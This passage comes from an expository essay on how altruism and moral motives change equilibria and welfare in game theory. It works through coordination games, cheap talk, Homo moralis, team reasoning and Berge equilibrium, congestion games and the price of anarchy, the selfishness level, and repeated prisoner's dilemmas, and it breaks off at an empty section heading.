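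Nash equilibrium does require this, and the requirement removes most of the problem in this game. The two equilibria without randomising have totals of 8 and 6, so in both, altruists do at least as well as selfish players. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/3 and the expected total is 5.3. This equilibrium is fragile, because if Ann thought Ben even slightly more likely to cooperate, she would cooperate for certain.

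In other games the problem remains. Suppose Ann and Ben use an old messaging app worth 2 to each of them, and a better one comes out that would be worth 5 to each if both switched. If only one switches, that person gets 3 and the other gets −1. Selfish people switch, because switching is better whatever the other does. But if α is above 1/3, staying with the old app is also an equilibrium. Ann would gain 1 by switching alone, but Ben would lose 3, so she stays for his sake, and Ben reasons the same way. Their beliefs about each other are correct, but they get a total of 4, whereas selfish people would get 10.

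Game theorists have disagreed about how much talk can help players coordinate when nothing binds them to what they say. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) discusses a well-known stag hunt in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 7 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. As Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Robert Aumann conjectured that an agreement to cooperate in such a game conveys no information about what the players will do, whereas Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would lead to the efficient outcome. Talk might not help because a selfish player who plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, since this raises the defector's payoff from 7 to 8, so honest and dishonest players would make the same promise.

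Altruism weakens this argument. If Ann plans to defect, her utility is 8 if Ben cooperates and 7 + 7α if he defects. Once α exceeds 1/7, she prefers that he defect too, so she has no reason to falsely promise to cooperate. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and −1, the same happens once α exceeds 1/2. Perfect altruists never gain by misleading each other, because any outcome is equally good for both.

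Altruists also need less trust to cooperate in Aumann's game. A selfish player cooperates only if they think the other will cooperate with probability at least 7/8, but for a perfect altruist 3/8 is enough. Both equilibria remain when players maximise the total, so Colman and colleagues say that nothing has changed strategically. This overlooks how much less risky cooperation becomes.

Heller and Kuzmics (2020) support the optimistic view of talk in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*. They study coordination games in which players have private preferences and can talk before they act. They look for equilibria that would survive any new opportunity to communicate and renegotiate. In these equilibria, players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. Perfect altruists with the same beliefs always have such an outcome,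 unless several are tied for best. So Corts's first result matters most when people can't talk before they act, or when there are too many people to reach an agreement.

### When a little altruism is worse than none

Corts's second result is that total welfare can be lower when people care somewhat about others but give their own payoffs more weight than when they are selfish. This can happen even without a coordination problem, when there is no doubt about what anyone will do. In that case, perfect altruists always reach the best outcome, because the outcome with the highest total welfare is always an equilibrium for them and they have only one equilibrium.

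To see how imperfect altruists can do worse, suppose Ann has an orchard and some spare animal feed, and her neighbour Ben is deciding whether to keep hens or goats. Giving Ben the feed lowers Ann's material payoff by 1, and goats would eat her trees, lowering it by 8. Ann and Ben choose at the same time, and their payoffs (Ann's first) are as follows.

| | Ben keeps hens | Ben keeps goats |
|---|---|---|
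| Ann keeps the feed | 10, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Ann gives the feed | 9, 5 | 1, 10 |

A selfish Ann keeps the feed whatever Ben does. Without feed, Ben prefers hens, and the total is 12.

Now let both have α = 0.5. Ann loses 1 by giving the feed and Ben gains at least 3, so she gives it whatever he does. Once Ben has the feed, he gains 5 more by switching from hens to goats, and Ann loses 8. He counts her loss as only 4, so he gets goats. The total is now 11. Ann would gladly give feed that Ben used on hens, but the feed also makes goats worthwhile for him, and he doesn't care enough about her trees to choose hens instead.

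| Altruism weight of both players | Equilibrium without randomising | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | No feed, hens | 12 |
| 1/9 to 1/3 | No feed and hens, or feed and goats | 12 or 11 |
| 1/3 to 5/8 | Feed, goats | 11 |
| Above 5/8 | Feed, hens | 14 |

So welfare can fall as altruism grows from a low level and then rise above where it started. If Ann alone became more generous, or if both neighbours did but not by enough, their total welfare would be lower than if both were selfish.

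Ann and Ben have different roles in this example, but Milchtaich (2012) shows in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that altruism can lower payoffs even between players in identical positions. However, if α rises gradually and the equilibrium moves smoothly with it, payoffs fall only when the equilibrium is unstable, which roughly means that a small change in what others do would push players further from it.

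The 8–4 game from the previous section has an unstable equilibrium of this kind, in which both players randomise. At α = 0.3 they cooperate with probability 0.85 and get 7.1 each on average. At α = 0.5 they cooperate with probability 1/3 and get only 4.9. Altruism makes cooperating more attractive, so players remain willing to randomise only if their partner is less likely to cooperate. Real players would probably not stay at such an equilibrium, so this is a less serious problem than the goats.

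### Bad conventions and Homo moralis

Altruism can also fail to help with an existing coordination problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between two conventions, such as two standards for equipment they share. Each gets 2 if both choose the better one, 1 if both choose the worse one, and nothing if they choose differently.

If Ben uses the worse convention, Ann's utility is 1 + α if she uses it too and 0 if she doesn't. She therefore stays with it at every α, and the more she cares about Ben, the more she would lose from a mismatch. She chooses the better convention if she thinks Ben will do so with probability at least 1/3. Altruism doesn't lower this threshold, because it multiplies all of her utilities by the same number, 1 + α.

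Alger and Weibull prove a similar result for any number of people. In their model, a person who uses the better convention gets a payoff of *a* for each other person who uses it, and a person who uses the worse one gets *b* for each other person who uses that, where *a* > *b*. It is an equilibrium for everyone to use the worse convention, no matter how altruistic they are.

The moralists from the previous section behave differently. Alger and Weibull call them *Homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from choosing x when the other player chooses y, a *Homo moralis* with degree of morality κ maximises

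(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The second term is the payoff this person would get if the other player made the same choice. Suppose again that Ben uses the worse convention. If Ann uses it too, both terms contain a payoff of 1, so her utility is 1. If she uses the better one, she actually gets 0 but would get 2 if Ben used it too, so her utility is 2κ. She therefore switches if κ is above 1/2. The better convention is still an equilibrium, because leaving it would lower her utility from 2 to κ. So if both players have κ above 1/2, the better convention is the only one of the two that is an equilibrium. With general payoffs the threshold is b/a, and it is the same for larger groups.

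A *Homo moralis* like Ann may know that Ben will stick with the worse convention and still choose the better one, because it would be right for both. Van Leeuwen and Alger distinguish this motive from magical thinking, where people overestimate how likely others are to choose as they do.

This can do harm when others don't share the motive. Suppose five people use the worse convention, which again pays 1 per match, while the better one pays 2. Each person matches with the four others and gets 4, so the total is 20. If one of them has κ above 1/2 and the others are selfish, there is an equilibrium in which the moralist switches and nobody follows. The moralist then gets nothing and the other four get 3 each, for a total of 12. An altruist would have stayed with the group.

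But in a population with varied degrees of morality, a few people who switch can start a cascade. Someone with degree of morality κ switches once the share of others using the better convention exceeds

(b − κa) / [(1 − κ)(a + b)].

With payoffs of 2 and 1, this threshold is 1/3 for a selfish person and falls to 0 at κ = 1/2. Alger and Weibull give two examples with 100 people who all start with the worse convention. In one, 5 people switch immediately and others follow until 21 have switched. The process stops there because everyone else is waiting for at least 22. In the other, only 1 person switches at first, but the number grows to 5, 10, 16, 32 and finally 100 because there is no gap in the thresholds. Altruists can't start such a cascade because none of them would switch first.

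Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated how moral each person in their experiment was, as measured by κ. Among the 112 people whose estimates were of a reasonable size, the median was 0.10 and the highest was 0.72. Someone at the median would abandon the worse convention alone only if it was less than a tenth as good as the better one. With payoffs of 2 and 1, this person would switch once about 30 percent of others had, while a selfish person would wait for 33 percent. But the estimates come from social dilemmas and bargaining, and people may think differently about conventions.

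### Team reasoning and mutual support

Most people would say Ann and Ben should obviously choose the convention that pays 2, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Ann should choose it if she expects Ben to, but Ben's choice likewise depends on what he expects of her, so neither can work out what to expect from the other.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning. Colman and colleagues explain that an ordinary player asks "What do I want, and what should I do to achieve it?", whereas a team reasoner asks what *we* want, finds the combination of strategies that is best for the group, and does their part in it. Two team reasoners therefore choose the better convention. They also cooperate in the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and −1, because mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. Colman and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people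 reason this way fairly often.

The main objection to team reasoning is that it departs from standard theory much more than altruism does. An altruist has unusual preferences but still chooses the best response to what others are likely to do, whereas a team reasoner doesn't start by predicting what Ben will do. If Ben reasons individually, Ann can end up with −1. Team reasoning also gives no answer when several combinations are tied for best, as they are for the altruists in Tilley's $9 game.

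Berge equilibrium, named after the mathematician Claude Berge, models mutual support. In a Berge equilibrium, no player's payoff would rise if the other players changed their strategies. Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped, which makes them easy to find. The concept therefore describes two people who each care only about the other, which is like having an infinite α.

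In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always helps the other player, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also the only Berge equilibrium in the stag hunt. But Berge equilibrium does not single out the better of the two conventions. If Ann uses the worse one, Ben helps her most by using it too, so both conventions are Berge equilibria. This is a serious weakness, because the right answer seems more obvious here than in the other two games.

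People who care only about each other can also end up worse off than selfish people would. Colman and colleagues list a game in which two selfish players would both get their second-best outcome. In the game's only Berge equilibrium, where each player tries to give the other the best outcome, both get their third-best.

Tilley gives an example with money, where the players care about themselves a little less than about each other. Each can hold firm or yield. If both hold firm, they get $20 each. If only one yields, that player gets nothing and the other gets $40. If both yield, they get $19 each. Suppose each player puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's, equivalent to α = 1.22.

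| | Other holds firm | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from holding firm | 20 | 18 |
| Utility from yielding | 22 | 19 |

Each player prefers to yield whatever the other does, so both yield and get $19. Each would have preferred, even for the other's sake, that both hold firm and get $20. Too much altruism has put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Imperfect altruists avoid this dilemma because both players hold firm at any α below 1.

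## Drivers choosing between roads

Traffic is the standard example of a game with very many players. Suppose many drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city by one of two roads, and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

Selfish drivers all take the short road, because it never takes longer than the long road, which takes an hour. With everyone on it, the short road also takes an hour, so nobody saves any time. If half the drivers switched to the long road, their trip would still take an hour, but the other half would arrive in 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

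An altruist also counts the delay they cause other drivers. If there are N drivers, one more on the short road adds 1/N hours to the trip of each of the xN drivers already there, or x hours in total. A driver with altruism weight α therefore compares x + αx hours on the short road with 1 hour on the long road. In equilibrium the two are equal, so a share 1/(1 + α) of drivers takes the short road and the average travel time is 1 − α/(1 + α)² hours.

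| Altruism weight | Share on the short road | Average hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A weight of only 0.25 achieves 64 percent of the possible saving. When everyone is on the short road, the first driver to leave it loses no time and saves the others an hour in total, and the next few to leave lose very little. Nobody's trip is longer than when all the drivers were selfish.

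Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that charging drivers a toll for the delay they cause gives them the same incentives as altruism, with α measuring how much a driver minds paying. Results about altruistic drivers therefore also apply to tolls.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost in its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For selfish drivers in the two-road example it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. At α = 0.5 it is only 1.04.

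Researchers usually want a guarantee for a whole family of games, so they look for the highest price of anarchy in the family. For many small drivers with the same α, and travel times that rise linearly with traffic, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit of 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5 the limit is 1.07, slightly higher than in the two-road example, because the worst case is a different pair of roads, where the long road takes 1.5 hours. Drivers with α = 0.5 then all take the short road and average 1 hour, when an average of 0.94 hours was possible.

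Altruism also limits the price of anarchy when travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. The price of anarchy is unbounded for selfish drivers, but it is at most 1/α for drivers whose weight is at least α.

The results so far, in which altruism only helps, depend on each driver being negligible, and they change when there are a few large players, such as haulage firms. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies several families of games with such players, building on work by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and each resource costs more per user as more players use it. In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its fixed cost. In a valid utility game, welfare depends on which resources the players cover between them,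 and covering one twice adds nothing.

| Family of games | Highest price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear costs, many small players | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Congestion, linear costs, each player picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Congestion, linear costs, any routes | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
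| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost sharing, n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | No limit |

A two-person example illustrates the cost-sharing result. Suppose Ann and Ben share a van that costs 3, and a van that costs 1 would do just as well. If Ann alone switched, she would pay 1 instead of 1.5, but Ben's bill would rise from 1.5 to 3. If Ann is selfish, she switches, Ben follows, and they split the cost of 1. But if α is above 1/3, they can get stuck with the expensive van because each stays for the other's sake, as with the messaging app in the previous section. The higher α is, the more expensive the van they can get stuck with.

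In valid utility games, altruism sometimes has no effect. Suppose one firm can serve either district 1 or district 2, and earns 1 in either. A second firm can serve district 1 or stay out, and earns 1 only if it is alone there. If the first firm serves district 1 and the second stays out, neither can increase its own profit or the number of districts served by changing only its own plan. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism α, even though the two firms could together serve both districts.

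### A road network where altruism hurts

Chen and colleagues construct a congestion game that reaches the limit of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). A three-driver version shows how altruism can do harm on the roads.

Ann, Ben and Carol each have their own bridge and their own street. Each can drive direct, using both, or take a detour over the other two drivers' bridges and along one of their streets. Ann's detour uses Ben's street, Ben's uses Carol's, and Carol's uses Ann's. The time each driver takes to cross a bridge is 1.5 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using it, so two drivers on the same bridge take 3 minutes each. The time to drive along a street is 1 minute multiplied by the number of drivers using it.

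If everyone drives direct, each trip takes 2.5 minutes and the total is 7.5 minutes. Selfish drivers always drive direct, because it is faster whatever the others do.

Now suppose all three take the detour. Each driver spends 3 minutes on each of two bridges and 1 minute alone on a street, so each trip takes 7 minutes and the total is 21. If Ann alone went back to her direct route, she would share her bridge with two others and her street with Carol, and her trip would take 6.5 minutes, half a minute less. Ben would gain as much time on one bridge as he lost on another. So would Carol, but she would also lose a minute on Ann's street. Ann therefore stays on the detour if α is at least 0.5. The others are in the same position, so the detours are an equilibrium for these values of α, with a total travel time 2.8 times that of selfish drivers.

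All three would save 4.5 minutes if they switched together but, as with the van, a driver who switches alone hurts somebody else. Altruism makes players reluctant to leave a bad arrangement whenever leaving would hurt others, so more arrangements become equilibria. Here it adds a bad equilibrium, while everyone driving direct, which is better, remains an equilibrium at every α.

The best equilibrium tends to improve as drivers become more altruistic. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues show that its total cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible. This limit falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1, while the limit for the worst equilibrium rises from 2.5 to 3.

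### How the proof works

The proof of the limit for linear congestion games uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no player wants to switch alone to the route they would take in the best outcome. Each player's cost is therefore no more than it would be after switching, plus α times the resulting change in everyone else's cost. Adding this up over all the players gives an upper limit on the total cost C of the equilibrium.

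We can then work out the upper limit one road at a time. It is enough to consider roads that cost each user 1 per user, since combinations of them can represent any other linear cost. If x players use such a road in equilibrium and y would use it in the best outcome, the road contributes at most

((1 + α)x + 1)y + α(1 − x)x.

For whole numbers x and y, this is never more than

(5 + 4α)/3 × y² + (1 − α)/3 × x².

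A road with x users has a total cost of x². So if C* is the lowest possible total cost, adding up over all the roads gives

C ≤ (5 + 4α)/3 × C* + (1 − α)/3 × C,

which rearranges to C/C* ≤ (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). The three-driver network reaches this limit at α = 0.5 because the two expressions are equal on every bridge (where x = 2 and y = 1) and on every street (where both are 1).

The proof assumes only that no player would do better by always using one particular route. The limit therefore also holds on average over many rounds when players learn by trial and error, as long as they end up doing at least as well as they would have by sticking to any single route.

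When each player picks just one resource from the same list, the limit of 4/(3 + α) holds only if nobody randomises. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, and a trip on either road takes one minute per driver using it. Their expected total travel time is 3 minutes, although they could get 2 by using different roads. If Ben tosses a coin, Ann's choice of road doesn't change the expected time for either of them, and the same is true for Ben if Ann tosses a coin, so this is an equilibrium at every α. If there are as many roads as drivers and everyone chooses at random, the ratio of the expected total to the lowest possible total approaches 2 as the number of drivers grows.

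### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a family, and the worst game may change as α changes, as Milchtaich (2021) stresses in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*. A rising price of anarchy therefore doesn't mean that altruism usually makes traffic worse. To learn how altruism affects traffic, we should hold the game fixed and change only α.

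Milchtaich finds that whether more altruism can lower welfare depends on the type of game. With many drivers who each make up a small share of traffic, it never does, even if costs are not linear. The same is true of large players who can split their traffic between routes, such as a firm with many lorries, provided costs are linear. If large players must each choose a single route, some networks have bad equilibria only at high α, as in the three-driver example. Milchtaich also identifies network shapes that rule this out.

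Real traffic seems to be far from the worst case even when drivers are selfish. *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) reports that empirical studies of real road networks find a price of anarchy close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, but it also proves that some networks with only three roads stay inefficient at every level of traffic. Whether altruism makes real congestion better or worse is an open empirical question. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of it in 2014.

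### When only some drivers are altruists

In the original two-road example, suppose some drivers are perfect altruists and the rest are selfish. The selfish drivers take the short road. The altruists take the long road if more than half of all drivers are on the short one. The average travel time is 0.81 hours if a quarter of the drivers are altruists and 0.75 hours if half are. Only half of the drivers therefore need to be altruists to reach the best outcome. For games where each player picks one resource, Martin Hoefer and Alexander Skopalik, whose work Rothe surveys, give an efficient method for finding the smallest number of altruists that makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

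But a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can also do worse than selfish drivers alone. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies this problem with self-driving cars in mind, since a planner might program some cars to be altruistic while people drive the rest. The following example adapts one of Brown's networks.

A thousand lorries and a thousand cars can each take road A or road B, but only the cars can use road C. Road A takes 1.9 hours, road C takes 1 hour, and road B takes x hours when x thousand vehicles use it. If everyone is selfish, all the lorries take road B, which then takes an hour, and all the cars take road C, so the total travel time is 2,000 hours.

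Now suppose the lorry drivers are perfect altruists. With a thousand vehicles on road B, each lorry driver counts an hour for their own trip and another hour for the delay to others, so they prefer road A, which takes 1.9 hours. As the lorries leave road B, cars move over from road C until road B again takes an hour. The car drivers are no better off than before, and each lorry driver loses 0.9 hours. The total travel time is now 2,900 hours, and this is the only equilibrium. Imperfect altruists can make the same mistake. With α = 0.5, the lorry drivers would take road A if it took 1.4 hours.

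The lorry drivers mistakenly treat the cars' routes as fixed. If one lorry returned to road B, one car would move to road C, and nobody would be delayed. An altruist who foresaw this would use road B.

Brown calculates that in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, where travel times rise linearly with traffic, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can have a total travel time up to 1 + m times that of entirely selfish drivers. Here m is the share of altruists or of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller, so the ratio is highest, at 1.5, when the population is evenly split. This is larger than 4/3, the maximum ratio between selfish traffic and the best possible outcome. However, the networks Brown uses to reach these ratios all have a road that is closed to the altruists and open to everyone else. If lorries could use road C, the harm in the example would disappear.

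*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves a more general result for the same kinds of network. If every driver can use every route, and every combination of road segments that would form a route is allowed, replacing selfish drivers with perfect altruists never raises the total. Both conditions matter. In one of the paper's examples, all drivers have the same routes available but one combination of segments is forbidden, and turning half of the drivers into altruists raises the total from 4 to 5.

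### Which two-strategy games altruists can harm

Altruists and selfish people also mix in settings other than roads. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) considers a large population in which everyone chooses between two strategies and gets the average payoff from meeting everyone else. Some players are selfish, and the others are perfect altruists, who choose whichever strategy raises average welfare at the margin.

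If a share u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the number of cooperators, which means that each extra cooperator adds more to welfare than the one before (or subtracts less). Here this requires R + P > S + T. If the function is concave, a change that raises welfare at the margin leads towards the best outcome. The function is concave in the two-road example, because each driver who leaves the short road does less good than the one before.

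The paper's example of harm is a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 22, 21, 20 and 1. A player who cooperates with a defector instead of defecting loses 19, while the defector gains only 2, so a few cooperators lower welfare and only a very large number raise it.

| Share cooperating | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 16.5 |
| 0.47 | 16.0 |
| 0.6 | 16.3 |
| 0.94 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 |

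Selfish players all defect and get a payoff of 20. If altruists make up less than 47 percent of the population, they defect too, because at any level of cooperation they could reach, one more cooperator would lower welfare. With more altruists, there is also an equilibrium in which exactly 47 percent of the population cooperates. Welfare is then at its lowest, 20 percent below the selfish level, but no altruist can improve it by changing strategy alone because the welfare curve is flat there.

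That equilibrium is fragile, like the randomised one in the previous section, but altruists' cooperation can do harm without it. If 60 percent of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, each has reason to continue, because one fewer cooperator would lower welfare. Yet average welfare is 16.3, with the altruists getting 13 each and the selfish players 21.2. The altruists would do better to defect together. Unless they make up at least 94 percent of the population, their cooperation leaves average welfare below 20.

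Convex welfare is necessary but not sufficient for altruists to do harm. Welfare is convex in the 8–4 game from earlier sections, since 8 + 4 is more than 10 + 0. But altruists do no harm there, because even the first cooperator raises the total. In a prisoner's dilemma, harm also requires 2P > S + T, meaning that a lone cooperator lowers the total.

### The selfishness level

The price of anarchy measures how bad the result can be for a given level of altruism. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead ask how much altruism is needed for an outcome with the highest total welfare to be an equilibrium. Each player maximises their own payoff plus s times total welfare. The selfishness level is the smallest s at which some such outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

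In the 8–4 game, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 16. A player who defects raises their own payoff from 8 to 10 but lowers the total from 16 to 10. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 8 + 16s is at least 10 + 10s, so the selfishness level, the smallest such s, is 1/3. In general, the level depends on the ratio of a player's gain from deviating to the resulting loss in total welfare, which here is 2/6. The equivalent altruism weight is s/(1 + s), or 1/4, which is the temptation threshold from the one-shot game. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines a similar measure that puts a weight of 1 − α on a player's own payoff and α on total welfare, which gives 1/4 without conversion.

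A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good result, because it concerns only the best equilibrium. In the 8–4 game, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α reaches 2/3.

By this measure, the need for altruism can fall or rise as a group grows. Suppose each of n people can give up an amount c so that every other person gains b. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as the group grows because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, contributions go into a common pot, which grows by some factor and is then shared equally. If the pot doubles, the selfishness level is 1 − 2/n, which rises as the group grows because each contributor gets back a smaller share. The equivalent α is 1/3 for four people and approaches 1/2 for very large groups.

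Some games have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that only perfect altruists can sustain the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer's examples include the tragedy of the commons, Cournot competition (where firms choose how much to produce) and Bertrand competition (where they choose prices). In the two competition models, welfare means the firms' combined profit and leaves out their customers.

Two examples show how differently such games can turn out. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest, at 36, when they produce 6 in total. Near this point, a small increase in one firm's output barely changes the combined profit but raises that firm's own profit, so any imperfect altruist produces slightly too much. The loss is small, since selfish firms earn 32 between them and firms with α = 0.5 earn 35.3, or 98 percent of the maximum.

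Now suppose the same firms choose prices, and all customers buy from the cheaper one. If both charge the best price, each earns 18. A firm that charges slightly less can take almost the whole 36 and leave the other with nothing. It does this if 36 exceeds 18 + 18α, which is true for every α below 1. The same reasoning applies at any lower price, so imperfect altruists undercut each other until they earn nothing, as selfish firms do.

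The two-road example resembles the first of these cases. Drivers split evenly between the roads only at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the average trip is less than 4 percent longer than the shortest possible average.

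## Two players in an endlessly repeated dilemma

Ann and Ben play the same prisoner's dilemma round after round, without ever knowing that a round is the last. Because they expect to meet again, Ann has to weigh what she gains by defecting today against what Ben may do tomorrow. The game need not go on forever. If another round follows each one with probability 0.9, and a payoff next round is worth 0.95 times as much as the same payoff today, then the discount factor δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

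The simplest way to deter defection is grim trigger, a strategy in which a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Suppose two selfish players use it in the 8–4 game (T = 10, R = 8, P = 4, S = 0). If Ann defects, she gets 10 instead of 8 today, but 4 instead of 8 in every later round. Her later losses are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, which matches or exceeds her gain of 2 if δ is at least 1/3. Ben's threat is credible because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the single round that they repeat. If each expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than to defect too.

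Grim trigger illustrates a more general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version in 1986 that uses only credible punishments. In the 8–4 game, a selfish player can always get at least 4 by defecting. Patient players could therefore average 8 each, or 5 for Ann and 8 for Ben. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium people will choose.

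### Grim trigger between altruists

As in the orchard, altruists are less tempted to harm others but also less willing to punish. Povey (2010) points out in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* that altruists also suffer less from a punishment that benefits somebody else.

To see the effect on temptation, let both players have altruism weight α. If Ann defects against a cooperating Ben, she gains T − R and he loses R − S, so her utility rises by T − R − α(R − S). Each later round of mutual defection costs both of them R − P, so her utility falls by (1 + α)(R − P). She cooperates if

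δ/(1 − δ) × (1 + α)(R − P) ≥ T − R − α(R − S),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ [T − R − α(R − S)] / [T − P − α(P − S)].

The threat to defect must also be credible, which requires α to be at most (P − S)/(T − P), the fear threshold from the one-shot game. Alger and Weibull derive both conditions and show that, as long as the threat is credible, altruists always need less patience than selfish players. Altruists find cheating less attractive and lose more when cooperation breaks down.

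The table gives the lowest δ at which grim trigger works in the 8–4 game and in the 6–2 game (where R = 6 and P = 2). The last column is for a different punishment, explained below.

| α | 8–4 game, grim trigger | 6–2 game, grim trigger | 6–2 game, cheater cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Not credible |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.44 | Not credible |
| 0.25 | Any δ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | Any δ | Fails | 0.27 |
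| 0.5 | Any δ | Fails | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | Any δ | Fails | 0.10 |
| 0.67 | Any δ | Any δ | Any δ |

In the 8–4 game, players with α of 1/4 or more don't need a threat to sustain cooperation, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round. Players with a lower α need a threat, and theirs is credible. In the 6–2 game, players need a threat until α reaches 2/3, but once α passes 1/4 they are no longer willing to answer defection with defection. Grim trigger therefore fails when α is between 1/4 and 2/3, however patient the players are.

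### A punishment that altruists will carry out

Alger and Weibull describe cooperation as unsustainable at these intermediate weights, although they also say that more general strategies fall outside the scope of their paper. At α = 0.5, mutual cooperation in the 6–2 game gives each player a utility of 9. If Ben defects, Ann can still get 5 by cooperating, and nothing he does can push her below that. Since 9 is more than 5, the folk theorem implies that some other strategy can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough.

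The players can sustain cooperation by making a cheater cooperate alone. At α = 0.5, a single round is a game of chicken, with an equilibrium in which Ann cooperates and Ben defects. If Ann cheats, they play this equilibrium forever (if Ben cheats, they swap roles). Cheating raises her utility from 9 to 10 in that round, but she then loses 4 in every later round. She cooperates if 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.2, compared with 0.5 for two selfish players.

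Neither player gains by unilaterally departing from this punishment, and Ben prefers it to mutual cooperation. A selfish player would get nothing from cooperating alone, but Ann gets something because she cares about Ben. This makes the punishment milder, though still harsh enough to deter her.

For general α in the 6–2 game, this punishment requires

δ ≥ (2 − 3α) / (5 − 5α).

At α = 1/4 this equals 1/3, the same as for grim trigger. With the right punishment for each α, the patience needed for cooperation therefore falls steadily from 0.5 to zero as altruism grows. The apparent gap between 1/4 and 2/3 comes from the choice of strategy.

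This punishment depends more on the players' expectations than grim trigger does. After Ann cheats, both must understand that she is the one who gives in. If she keeps defecting in the hope that Ben will back down, each may hold out for the other to yield, as in any game of chicken. But Ben has no reason to call off the punishment, whereas two selfish players using grim trigger would both gain by dropping it and cooperating again.

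A selfish partner is harder for an altruist to deter. Suppose Ann has α = 0.5 and Ben is selfish. The only equilibrium of a single round of the 6–2 game is for Ann to cooperate and Ben to defect. This is Ben's favourite outcome, so reverting to it forever after he cheats would reward him. Ann could instead demand a penance in which Ben cooperates for one round while she defects, after which both cooperate again. If he refuses, he still owes the penance. He gains 4 by cheating but loses 6 in the next round, so he is deterred if δ is at least 2/3. At that δ he also accepts the penance, and Ann is happy to impose it. Two rounds of penance reduce the requirement to about 0.58, which is still more patience than two selfish players need with grim trigger.

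### Moralists in the repeated dilemma

The moralists from earlier sections, who put weight κ on what would happen if the other player acted as they do, can also use grim trigger. Alger and Weibull show that they need

δ ≥ [T − R − κ(T − P)] / [(1 − κ)(T − P)],

and that their threat is credible only if κ is at most (P − S)/(R − S). In the 8–4 game, moralists with κ = 0.1 need a δ of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for altruists with α = 0.1.

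For both altruists and moralists, grim trigger fails over a range of κ exactly when T − R exceeds P − S, as in the 6–2 game. The paper claims that moralists of every degree can sustain cooperation in such games even though some altruists can't, but its own conditions contradict this. At κ = 0.4, a moralist facing a defector gets 2.4 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so the threat to defect isn't credible. But the moralist is still tempted to defect against a cooperator, since that gives 6.8 and cooperating gives 6. Grim trigger therefore fails for moralists with κ between 1/3 and 1/2.

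### When altruists have a comfortable fallback

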